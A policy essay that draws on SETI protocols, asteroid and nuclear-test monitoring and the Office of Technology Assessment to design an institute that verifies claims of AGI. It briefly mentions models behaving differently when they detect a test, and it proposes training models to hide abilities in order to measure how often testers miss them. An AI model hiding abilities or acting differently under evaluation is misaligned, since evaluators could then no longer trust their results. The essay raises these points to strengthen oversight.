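SETI researchers have had a protocol since 1989. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) says the original version required a discoverer to say nothing in public until others had verified the signal. The discoverer would then inform the UN secretary-general and, through the International Astronomical Union, other observers. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent association of space experts, adopted a shorter text in 2010. In 2022 its SETI committee set up a group to revise that text, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025). More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part, according to an academy press release (2026).

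The result is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It has eight principles and no penalties. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe the 1989 original as a voluntary framework, and the new text is also voluntary. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how well each principle would suit a company-owned AI model.

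| Principle | What it asks of SETI researchers | Would it suit a company's model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate evidence | Check the finding thoroughly, ideally with several facilities and organisations using different instruments and methods | Yes, if outside testers have a right to use the model |
| 2. Sharing information | Answer questions promptly and honestly, label speculation, correct false alarms and protect researchers; no duty to disclose checks before confirmation | Mostly, but with a time limit on secrecy |
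| 3. Announcing a confirmed finding | Report promptly and fully to the public, scientists and the UN secretary-general, with a peer-reviewed report and the data; discoverers should have the chance to announce first | The duty to report would; the right to speak first would not |
| 4. Keeping data | Store the evidence in at least two places in different regions, and share data and code so that others can replicate the result | Storage would; open sharing would not |
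| 5. Protecting evidence | Keep tamper-proof records and seek international protection for the signal's radio frequencies | The records would; frequencies have no counterpart |
| 6. Advice after detection | Maintain a standing sub-committee with experts in science, ethics, law, social science and communication | Yes |
| 7. Replying | Send no reply until international consultations, through the UN and other representative bodies, have taken place | Only by analogy |
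| 8. Ethics and law | Act honestly, work with ethicists and comply with relevant laws | Yes, though it is too general to settle much |

Most of the difficulties come from ownership. Nobody owns a radio signal from space, so a rival observatory can check it without permission. A second team can check an AI model only if the developer agrees or the law compels it. The team also needs the exact version the first team tested, and developers often change their models. One remedy, suggested by the fifth principle, is for the institute to record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at the first test. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the testers would notice if someone substituted a weaker or stronger version.

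The rule on secrecy is risky when applied to AI. Astronomers gain little by prolonging their checks, but a developer could use an unconfirmed AGI internally for months while the checking continued. A protocol could set a deadline after which the institute would announce that it was investigating a model, even if it had not reached a verdict.

In SETI, the people who discover a signal get to announce it first because they deserve the credit. If a company had that right, its announcement would also be an advertisement. The institute should therefore announce the finding itself, preferably when stock markets are closed. It should publish its methods, scores and margins of error, but it could not share everything the way astronomers do, because publishing the weights of a generally intelligent machine would let anyone with enough computers run it.

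Telling the UN secretary-general would inform every government, but it might be too slow for an AI emergency. A direct channel to China may soon exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A protocol could include using the hotline to tell Beijing about a confirmed finding shortly before telling the public, so Chinese officials would be less likely to first learn of an American AGI from a rumour.

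The seventh principle leaves the decision to reply to humanity as a whole, though one observatory could otherwise make it alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule against releasing the model, or using it to build a stronger one, until governments had consulted each other. A voluntary rule is much less likely to hold for AI, because a developer that waits could lose its lead over competitors, while astronomers lose nothing by postponing a reply.

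### How often an alarm would be false

Verification matters because even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, an institute tests 20 models, one of which is generally intelligent. The test catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, so on average it would produce 0.9 correct flags and 1.9 false alarms.

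On average, the test produces 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones, or 2.8 in all. The chance that a flag is correct is 0.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 32 percent. If the institute announced AGI after every flag, it would be wrong about two times in three.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The true case then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of passing both tests, and each of the other models has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 probability. The institute could also flag any model that passes either test.

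| Rule for flagging a model | Chance of missing the true case | Average false flags among the other 19 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes a single test | 10% | 1.9 | 32% |
| It passes both of two independent tests | 19% | 0.19 | 81% |
| It passes at least one of two independent tests | 1% | 3.61 | 22% |

Requiring a model to pass both tests makes an announcement far more reliable but nearly doubles the chance of missing a real AGI. The institute could privately do a closer examination of any model that passes one test, and announce a finding only if the model passes both.

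False alarms would be an even greater problem in years when no model qualified. With one test and 20 unqualified models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88 percent. With two independent tests, the chance falls to 18 percent, which still means a false announcement about once every five or six rounds.

Real tests are not independent. A model's training data may have included material resembling both tests, as apparently happened with a Gemini model and the colour code of ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. Both teams may use the same set-up or neglect the same ability, such as vision. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, both teams' results may be misleading in the same way.

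If half of each test's false flags came from such a shared cause, both tests would flag about one of the 19 unqualified models. Only about 45 percent of double flags would then be correct, rather than 81 percent. Repeating the same test with new staff would achieve little. The second team should write its own tasks, choose its own set-up and keep both secret from the developer, much as SETI researchers are supposed to use different instruments and methods.

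### Graded alerts

An institute also needs something to tell the public when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Astronomers have two scales for this purpose.

The Rio scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed in 2000, rates claims of alien intelligence from 0 to 10. In its revised form, researchers multiply a score for how important the discovery would be by an estimate of how credible the claim is. A claim with an importance of 9 and a credibility of one in ten scores about 1. Researchers raise or lower the score as evidence comes in.

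The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, rates the danger an asteroid poses from 0 to 10, based on the chance of an impact and the energy it would release. Level 0 means negligible danger, levels 2 to 4 call for attention from astronomers, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how such an alert can work. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile in December 2024. By late January 2025, they put the chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 at more than 1 percent. It appeared to be between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, so it reached level 3. Crossing 1 percent also prompted a formal notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Within a week, further observations had nearly ruled out an impact, and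 the rating returned to 0.

The odds rose before they fell because of how astronomers calculate them. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the band is 100 Earths wide and Earth lies inside it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1 in 100. Better observations might shrink the band to 32 Earths, and if Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 percent. If the band then shrinks further and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. Space agencies had explained this pattern beforehand, so withdrawing the warning looked like the system working rather than an embarrassing mistake.

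An AGI scale could borrow the practice of publishing uncertain estimates and revising them openly, but it should not combine importance and credibility into one number. If the two were multiplied, a dubious claim of superintelligence (9 × 0.1) would get the same score as solid evidence of a minor advance (1 × 0.9), though they call for different responses. The institute could instead publish a model's apparent level of ability and, separately, its own confidence in that result.

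The alert level could also determine whom the institute informs. After one positive test, it might tell only the developer and the second team, and the developer would preserve the tested version. After a second positive test, the institute would brief the president and congressional leaders, then foreign governments, and then the public within a fixed number of days.

The institute's confidence in a positive finding would rest partly on judgement, whereas astronomers calculated the impact odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 from well-understood physics. An alert about one company's model could also make its competitors work faster, while publishing an asteroid's impact odds doesn't change its orbit.

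### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

One private contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft, specified who would check a claim of AGI. Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offer its models to software developers through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, until OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

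The agreement also reduced how much depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but the clause ended in April, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who has traced its successive wordings. OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, so nobody knows how well the panel would have worked.

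An institute should copy the clause's separation between the company that makes the claim and the experts who check it. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built an AGI, so OpenAI could have avoided a review by saying nothing. A public institute would need the power to start an investigation itself.

### What governments and developers could do next

A confirmed finding is of little use if nobody can act on it. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

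The letter warns that automated research could improve AI faster than people can learn to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each has a reason not to. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

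The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter it covers asks for the ability to slow AI development, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree. This wording probably attracted signatures, but it leaves open when development should be slowed. A detection institute's findings could serve as the agreed signal.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, called for developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when they found any. It cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought AGI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and because the question was about danger rather than general intelligence, the experts might not have wanted a pause for an AGI that seemed safe.

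Amodei has since offered a more detailed plan. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in what models can do. His November essay outlines a federal law for frontier developers. They would have to assess a new model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Models that crossed set capability thresholds would need matching gains in safety and security, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

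The most novel element is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This resembles the SETI rule against replying, but it would not require anyone to declare the model an AGI. An agency would only have to judge whether the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, which is much easier.

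The wait would also give an institute time to test. METR's team needed 77 days to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Two weeks would be enough to run existing benchmarks, but probably not for a second team to check a surprising result with its own tests.

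Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can make AI safe. Several critics consider his plan far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Anthropic's 14 days are like slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

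Two other critics, Gould and Bostock (2026), estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei, by comparison, hoped in September that pacing might bring "an extra year or two". The delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

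*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a similar conclusion. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This is weak confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, and a flaw in it could make both estimates wrong. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

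Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. He still supports the testing, the resident evaluators and the government's power to block a model. He accepts that officials would face disputed judgement calls, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A detection institute would not remove those disputes, though it could give officials evidence that did not come from the developer.

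David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He means that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. The plan would protect small firms by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, but a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up with the leaders.

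*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Amodei wants both, and in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Liability may make a developer more careful, but courts generally award damages after someone has been harmed. An institute might detect AGI before it had harmed anyone, and a government that relied on liability alone could not then act on the warning.

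## What do precedents in other technical agencies show?

A government can act on a finding of AGI only if its institute still exists when the evidence appears. An American institute would need funding from Congress every year, perhaps through a long period in which it found nothing. Four earlier efforts suggest how hard that would be. Congress ended NASA's search for signals from alien civilisations in 1993, and in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on what new technologies might do. NASA's search for asteroids that could hit the Earth has continued for decades, as has the monitoring of nuclear explosions by the US Air Force, later joined by an international network.

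### NASA's search for alien signals

NASA took up the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) without any law requiring it to. John Billingham, a doctor who had worked on the Apollo spacesuits, began pressing the agency to do so in the late 1960s. In 1971 he and Bernard Oliver, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, published a design for a thousand radio dishes, each 100 metres across, that would cost $10 billion. According to Stephen Garber's chapter in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), the design made SETI look like an all-or-nothing undertaking, and it received no funding for several years as a result. NASA began funding more modest studies in 1975.

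Natural radio sources spread their energy over a range of frequencies, so a signal confined to a very narrow band probably comes from a transmitter. NASA's engineers therefore built receivers that split radio waves into a great many narrow channels and searched each one. They tested a prototype on a known signal, from the one-watt transmitter of the Pioneer 10 spacecraft 4.5 billion miles away, and detected it. One NASA centre would then point large telescopes at selected nearby stars while another scanned the whole sky.

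NASA spent $140,000 on the programme in fiscal 1975 and never more than $2.5 million in any year before 1990. As the search itself approached, the budget rose to $4.2 million in 1990 and about $12 million in each of the next three years, still only about 0.1 percent of NASA's total budget. Garber's figures add up to $56.9 million for the whole period, whereas Billingham, who ran the programme, gives just under $78 million.

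Members of Congress had mocked NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence since 1978, when Senator William Proxmire gave it a "Golden Fleece", his award for wasteful spending. Proxmire had all its funding for 1982 removed, but the astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded him to change his mind, and the funding returned the next year. In 1990 Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid for 75 cents. Veggeberg's *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor", because a joke about little green men was an easy way for a member to get into print. In 1992 the programme was renamed the High Resolution Microwave Survey, which The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search for Signs Of Other Civilizations* described as an attempt to avoid ridicule and cuts.

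The new name protected the programme only briefly. NASA began the search on 12 October 1992, planning to run it for ten years at a cost of about $100 million. In the first year the team spent 200 hours observing nearby stars and mapped part of the sky, but no promising signal held up when checked again. On 22 September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada offered a last-minute amendment to end the programme, and 77 senators voted with him. The programme accounted for $12.3 million of an $87 billion bill, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993). House and Senate negotiators then left $1 million, which NASA could spend only on closing the programme down, according to the institute's *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993).

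Committees of the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed the search in 1982 and 1991. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the chance of success was so small that it could be treated as zero, and Sagan answered that arguments about the odds were no substitute for looking. Garber attributes the cancellation to politics. The programme built much of its own equipment, so it had few contractors to lobby for it, and neither astronomers nor biologists regarded it as theirs. NASA had little influence left after just fighting hard to save its space station. Bryan refused to meet anyone from the programme.

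Castro leaves all this out. He correctly describes the SETI Institute as the hub of the field for nearly four decades, but it is a private nonprofit that worked as a NASA contractor. It survived the loss of the NASA programme because wealthy donors rescued it, including Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and several leaders of Hewlett-Packard and Intel. The institute raised $7.5 million to continue the study of nearby stars, but nobody took over NASA's survey of the whole sky.

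Private funding was also uncertain. Allen later gave $25 million towards a planned array of 350 dishes, but the institute built only 42. These began operating in 2007. In April 2011 the institute had to put them into hibernation because the National Science Foundation and the state of California had cut their support. The array reopened that December with $200,000 from the public and help from the Air Force.

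A public institute for AGI that lost its funding would have a harder time finding suitable donors than SETI did. The computer millionaires who paid for SETI had nothing to gain from a particular answer about aliens. Many of the people able and willing to fund a search for AGI today own shares in AI companies, and the institute's findings would affect their value.

Federal money for SETI has returned only in small amounts. *Searches for Technosignatures* (Wright, 2019) counts nine federal grants for actual searches since 1993, worth $4.7 million. The first began in 2001, and funding over the next 18 years averaged about $260,000 a year, enough for one or two full-time jobs. Researchers adopted the word "technosignatures", meaning signs of alien technology, partly because "SETI" had become a liability. A NASA official said in 2018 that the new word "doesn't provoke as many antibodies" at the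 agency.

In the same year, the House considered giving NASA $20 million over two years for work with private groups on technosignatures (Davis, 2018, *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is getting a signal boost*). The provision never became law, though NASA opened some of its grant competitions to technosignature proposals. In 2022 it narrowed one of those competitions again, requiring applicants to show that their work would mainly advance the study of planets around other stars. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) puts NASA's technosignature grants from 1994 to 2024 at $4.2 million, about a third of what the agency spent on SETI in 1993 alone.

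The long gap also damaged the field's expertise. By Wright's count, only five people in the United States had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences for work mainly on SETI by 2019. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a workshop on what NASA should support, attributes the field's immaturity to a lack of regular funding. If Congress closed an AGI institute and reopened it after a scare, its evaluators might have long since left to work for developers.

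Margot's own search offers two technical ideas that an AGI institute could use. He has observed more than 70,000 stars and recorded about 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology. A negative result like this still limits how common transmitters could be. If a fraction *p* of stars had a transmitter that the search would detect, the chance of finding none among *n* stars would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding nothing among 3,000 stars would suggest that fewer than one in 1,000 has such a transmitter. A negative result about AI would go out of date much faster, because developers replace their models every few months.

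The other idea is to measure how often a search misses its target. Margot's team planted 10,000 artificial signals in its data, and its software found 94 percent of them. When the team imitated a method that many other searches use, the figure fell as low as 5.7 percent for signals whose frequency drifted fastest. An AGI institute could similarly train models to hide an ability and check how many of them its testers caught. Without such a figure, nobody would know how reassuring a negative finding should be.

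### NASA's search for asteroids

In the 1990s members of Congress asked NASA to find the largest near-Earth asteroids. By 2010 astronomers had located nearly all of the roughly 1,000 potentially hazardous ones more than a kilometre across, according to Dagle in *NASA’s Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*. A 2005 law set a much harder target, requiring NASA to find 90 percent of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. It also added warning of asteroid impacts to the agency's basic purposes. Congress named the law after George Brown, who had been the only former scientist in the House when it dropped SETI. He had considered SETI valid science.

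Ground-based telescopes in Arizona, Hawaii and elsewhere photograph the sky and pick out objects that move against the stars. Observers around the world send their measurements to one central office, the Minor Planet Center, which works out rough orbits and publishes them. A NASA team in California then calculates the orbits more precisely and looks for possible impacts. The astronomers also estimate how many objects they haven't yet found by counting asteroids in one part of the sky and scaling up. With that estimate, NASA can tell Congress what share of the search it has finished.

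The share rose from 24 percent in September 2014 to 45 percent in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA therefore missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. The share grew by about two percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 90 percent around 2048. Progress may also be slowing. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) put the share at 40 percent in January 2019, so it rose only five points in the next six years, although changes in the estimated total can also move the percentage.

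Lack of money was part of the trouble. Dreier notes that Congress set the 2005 target without funding it, and the search made little headway for about five years. Spending then grew more than fortyfold in ten years. Much of the increase paid for space missions, including one that deliberately struck an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. The programme that finds and tracks asteroids had $41 million in fiscal 2025, more than three times what SETI received at its peak, before adjusting for inflation. Congress repeated the mistake of 2005 on a smaller scale in Section 1535, which created the Pentagon's AGI steering committee and gave it a deadline but no money or staff.

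The other obstacle was the telescopes. Mainzer (2025), in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, told Congress that existing ones were not sensitive enough to spot enough asteroids while they were still distant and faint. Many asteroids are as dark as coal, but sunlight warms them, so they glow in infrared. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for that glow. Its estimated cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and funding shortages delayed its launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reported that it was ahead of that schedule. NASA expects the telescope to take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 percent target, so it will probably finish in the late 2030s.

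NASA ran both asteroid hunting and SETI, which scanned the sky for something rare, and panels of the National Academies supported both, but in different terms. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) quotes a recommendation that NASA "fully support" the development, launch and operation of NEO Surveyor. The endorsement of SETI was vaguer, which let NASA leave SETI unfunded. When auditors criticized the agency for this in 2019, it replied that the two most recent surveys of astronomy had praised the subject but had not recommended that NASA pay for it.

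The danger from asteroids was also much easier to believe in. In February 2013 a rock 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. In July 2019 an asteroid at least 60 metres across passed well inside the Moon's orbit on the same day that astronomers discovered it. Such near misses show legislators that the search is incomplete and that a gap in it could be dangerous. SETI had no near misses, and its supporters had to ask for more money after each year without a detected signal.

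Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Only 12 percent said the same about sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review. SETI also fascinated the public, but critics could call it a luxury. One congressman said in 1990 that the country could not "spend money on curiosity" while it had a deficit.

The asteroid programme is less secure than its growth suggests. As of May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw the office that runs it, with help from a contractor. That year the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent. The Planetary Society, an advocacy group that Sagan helped to found, campaigned against the cut. *NASA is funded. Now what?* (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026) reports that NASA began 2026 with a full budget.

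An AGI institute would sit somewhere between the two programmes. Many people regard advanced AI as dangerous, but they have not seen an AGI do harm, and experts disagree about what one is, whereas astronomers can agree on whether an asteroid is 140 metres across. The institute could still set a target that didn't depend on a definition of AGI, such as testing 90 percent of all models above a certain size within 30 days of their first internal use. Congress could then see each year what share of these models the institute had tested, even if it had found nothing.

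### Detecting nuclear explosions

In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Air Force the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The Air Force fitted weather planes with paper filters to trap radioactive dust and flew them regularly along the edges of the Soviet Union. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb, in what is now Kazakhstan. Five days later, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters.

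The particles on the filter paper contained a mixture of elements that decay at different known rates. From the proportions that remained, chemists worked out when the atoms had split, and they concluded that the particles came from a bomb. A panel of scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer checked the evidence, and President Truman told the public on 23 September, less than four weeks after the test. American intelligence analysts had thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, almost four years later than the actual test. Castro wants a search that settles a question experts are only guessing at, and this is a much better example of one than SETI.

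The international successor to those flights is the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996. It will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, lists four kinds of station.

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground from an underground explosion |
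| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean from an underwater explosion |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the air, below the range of human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |

The first stations began sending data to Vienna in 2000, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. By November 2025 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported. Governments fund the work through annual contributions based mainly on the size of their economies. The headquarters processes the data and sends them to member states, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The organisation therefore doesn't have to accuse a country, but a government that dislikes the evidence can dispute what it means.

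The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, from 2006 to 2017. North Korea has never signed the treaty and gave the inspectors no help. Its engineers could dig deep enough to trap most of the radioactive material, but they couldn't stop the ground from shaking, and seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of the waves. A country trying to hide a test would have to suppress several physical effects at once, while stations in other countries continued to record them.

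Analysts can also check one type of sensor against another. Seismic waves show within minutes that something has exploded and roughly where. Radioactive gas, if any escapes, may take days or weeks to reach a station, but it can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The two methods make errors for unrelated reasons. An earthquake can look like an explosion in seismic data, for example, but it does not release fission products. An AGI institute would struggle to get that independence from two written tests, because the same training data can make both results unreliable.

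The treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, have not. The organisation has spent nearly 30 years preparing for a treaty that is not in force, but governments have kept funding it. The United States is close to finishing its share of the stations, with one in Antarctica among the last, according to an April 2026 CTBTO headline. But until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

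The system has survived partly because no single legislature controls its budget, and partly because its data are useful even when nobody is testing nuclear weapons. Scientists use the data to study earthquakes, volcanoes and whale songs. By January 2026, the world had gone longer without a nuclear test than at any time since 1945, and a body that did nothing but monitor tests might have had trouble justifying its existence.

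When an AI model gains a new ability, it doesn't produce a signal that outsiders can detect, like the seismic waves or airborne traces that a nuclear test can produce. The nearest equivalent is the computing power needed for a large training run, but the same data centre could be used to train a general intelligence or to answer millions of routine questions. Monitoring computing power is therefore more like looking for nuclear reactors than detecting a nuclear test, because it shows who has the means to build an advanced system but not what they have built.

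Without a physical signal to detect, an AGI institute would have to rely on a legal right of entry or on developers cooperating because it benefits them, as makers of face-recognition software do when they submit it to NIST for testing. Both are weaker than a physical signal because a court or a new Congress can take away a legal right, and a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

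The fourth precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technology to legislators, not to search for a signal. The idea had support from both parties. A Democratic Congress passed the law and a Republican president signed it, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* points out.

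A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. Committees asked for studies, and the board decided which to approve. Staff spent months on each study, advised by panels of outside experts and people the technology would affect. The reports usually set out several options and left the choice to Congress. By the 1990s the office had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. It produced about 750 reports and shorter papers over its lifetime, on subjects from nuclear war to medical technology.

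*The OTA Legacy*, the farewell publication of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), explains how OTA differed from two other agencies that serve Congress. The General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service gave quick answers on current legislation. OTA's reports were longer and more technical.

The purpose of the Office of Technology Assessment was never entirely settled. Some of its founders imagined an early-warning service that would spot problems before legislators knew to ask about them, while committee chairmen wanted help with the bills they were considering. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* says that the second director, Russell Peterson, tried to make the office more independent in the late 1970s by drawing up its own list of priorities. This was closer to the early-warning idea, but it neglected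 the committees whose support the office needed. Later directors mostly worked on what committees requested.

An AGI institute would face the same conflict. If it examined only the models that Congress or an agency asked about, it would probably miss the first AGI, because few people would know the model existed. If it chose its own subjects, it would sometimes announce findings its funders did not want to hear. The law creating the institute would have to reserve part of its budget for investigations it initiated itself.

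Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, including Congress's own. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, notes that critics had raised similar doubts before the office existed. Legislators also complained that its studies took too long, often a year or more, and sometimes arrived after the relevant vote. The office closed on 29 September 1995, about two years after Senator Richard Bryan's amendment ended NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

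OTA's board, with equal numbers from each party, had protected the office from charges of bias, but it could not protect the budget once the new majority wanted savings. OTA's work benefited everyone in Congress only slightly. Few voters had heard of the office, and it had no figure like the asteroid hunters' 45 percent to show what would remain undone without it. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so a future Congress could bring the office back with an appropriation.

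Members of Congress introduced bills in 2003 and 2004 to restore funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or to create something like it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). The House science committee held a hearing on the question, *Experts Needed* (2019), in December of that year. Congress preferred to expand an agency it already had, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had begun writing technology assessments as an experiment in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reports that GAO had produced 16 of them by 2019, fewer than one a year. GAO then opened a science and technology office, which it planned to enlarge from 49 analysts to 140, about the size of OTA's staff when OTA closed.

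Congress also commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser for Congress. The study did not evaluate reviving OTA, because GAO had already started to fill the gap OTA left. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), Harvard's Ash Center still sees room for a new office, and it discusses how to build political support for one before discussing how it should work. That order seems right, given that Congress defunded OTA in 1995.

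A new task is safer from hostile legislators inside an established agency than in a new body, because it has no separate budget line for them to cut. But the parent agency can let the task shrink unnoticed. GAO wrote technology assessments for about 17 years before it opened a dedicated office, which began with roughly a third as many people as OTA had employed. If Congress gave the search for AGI to an existing agency, it could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of evaluations each year.

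The complaint about slow reports would apply even more to AI. Models can improve greatly in two months, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September 2026 showed. A study that took a year, with panels of advisers and a board to approve it, would describe outdated models. The institute would need to publish short, frequent results and keep long studies for questions that change slowly, such as how to define its levels of ability.

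### Conditions for success

An agency's ability to find what it is looking for and its ability to stay open seem to depend on different conditions. SETI could look for signals without anyone's permission, but this did not protect its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute and bipartisan support, but it closed after 23 years when the majority in Congress changed. Asteroid detection and nuclear monitoring programs addressed dangers that most people took seriously, had a numerical measure of their performance, and had supporters who would object to cuts.

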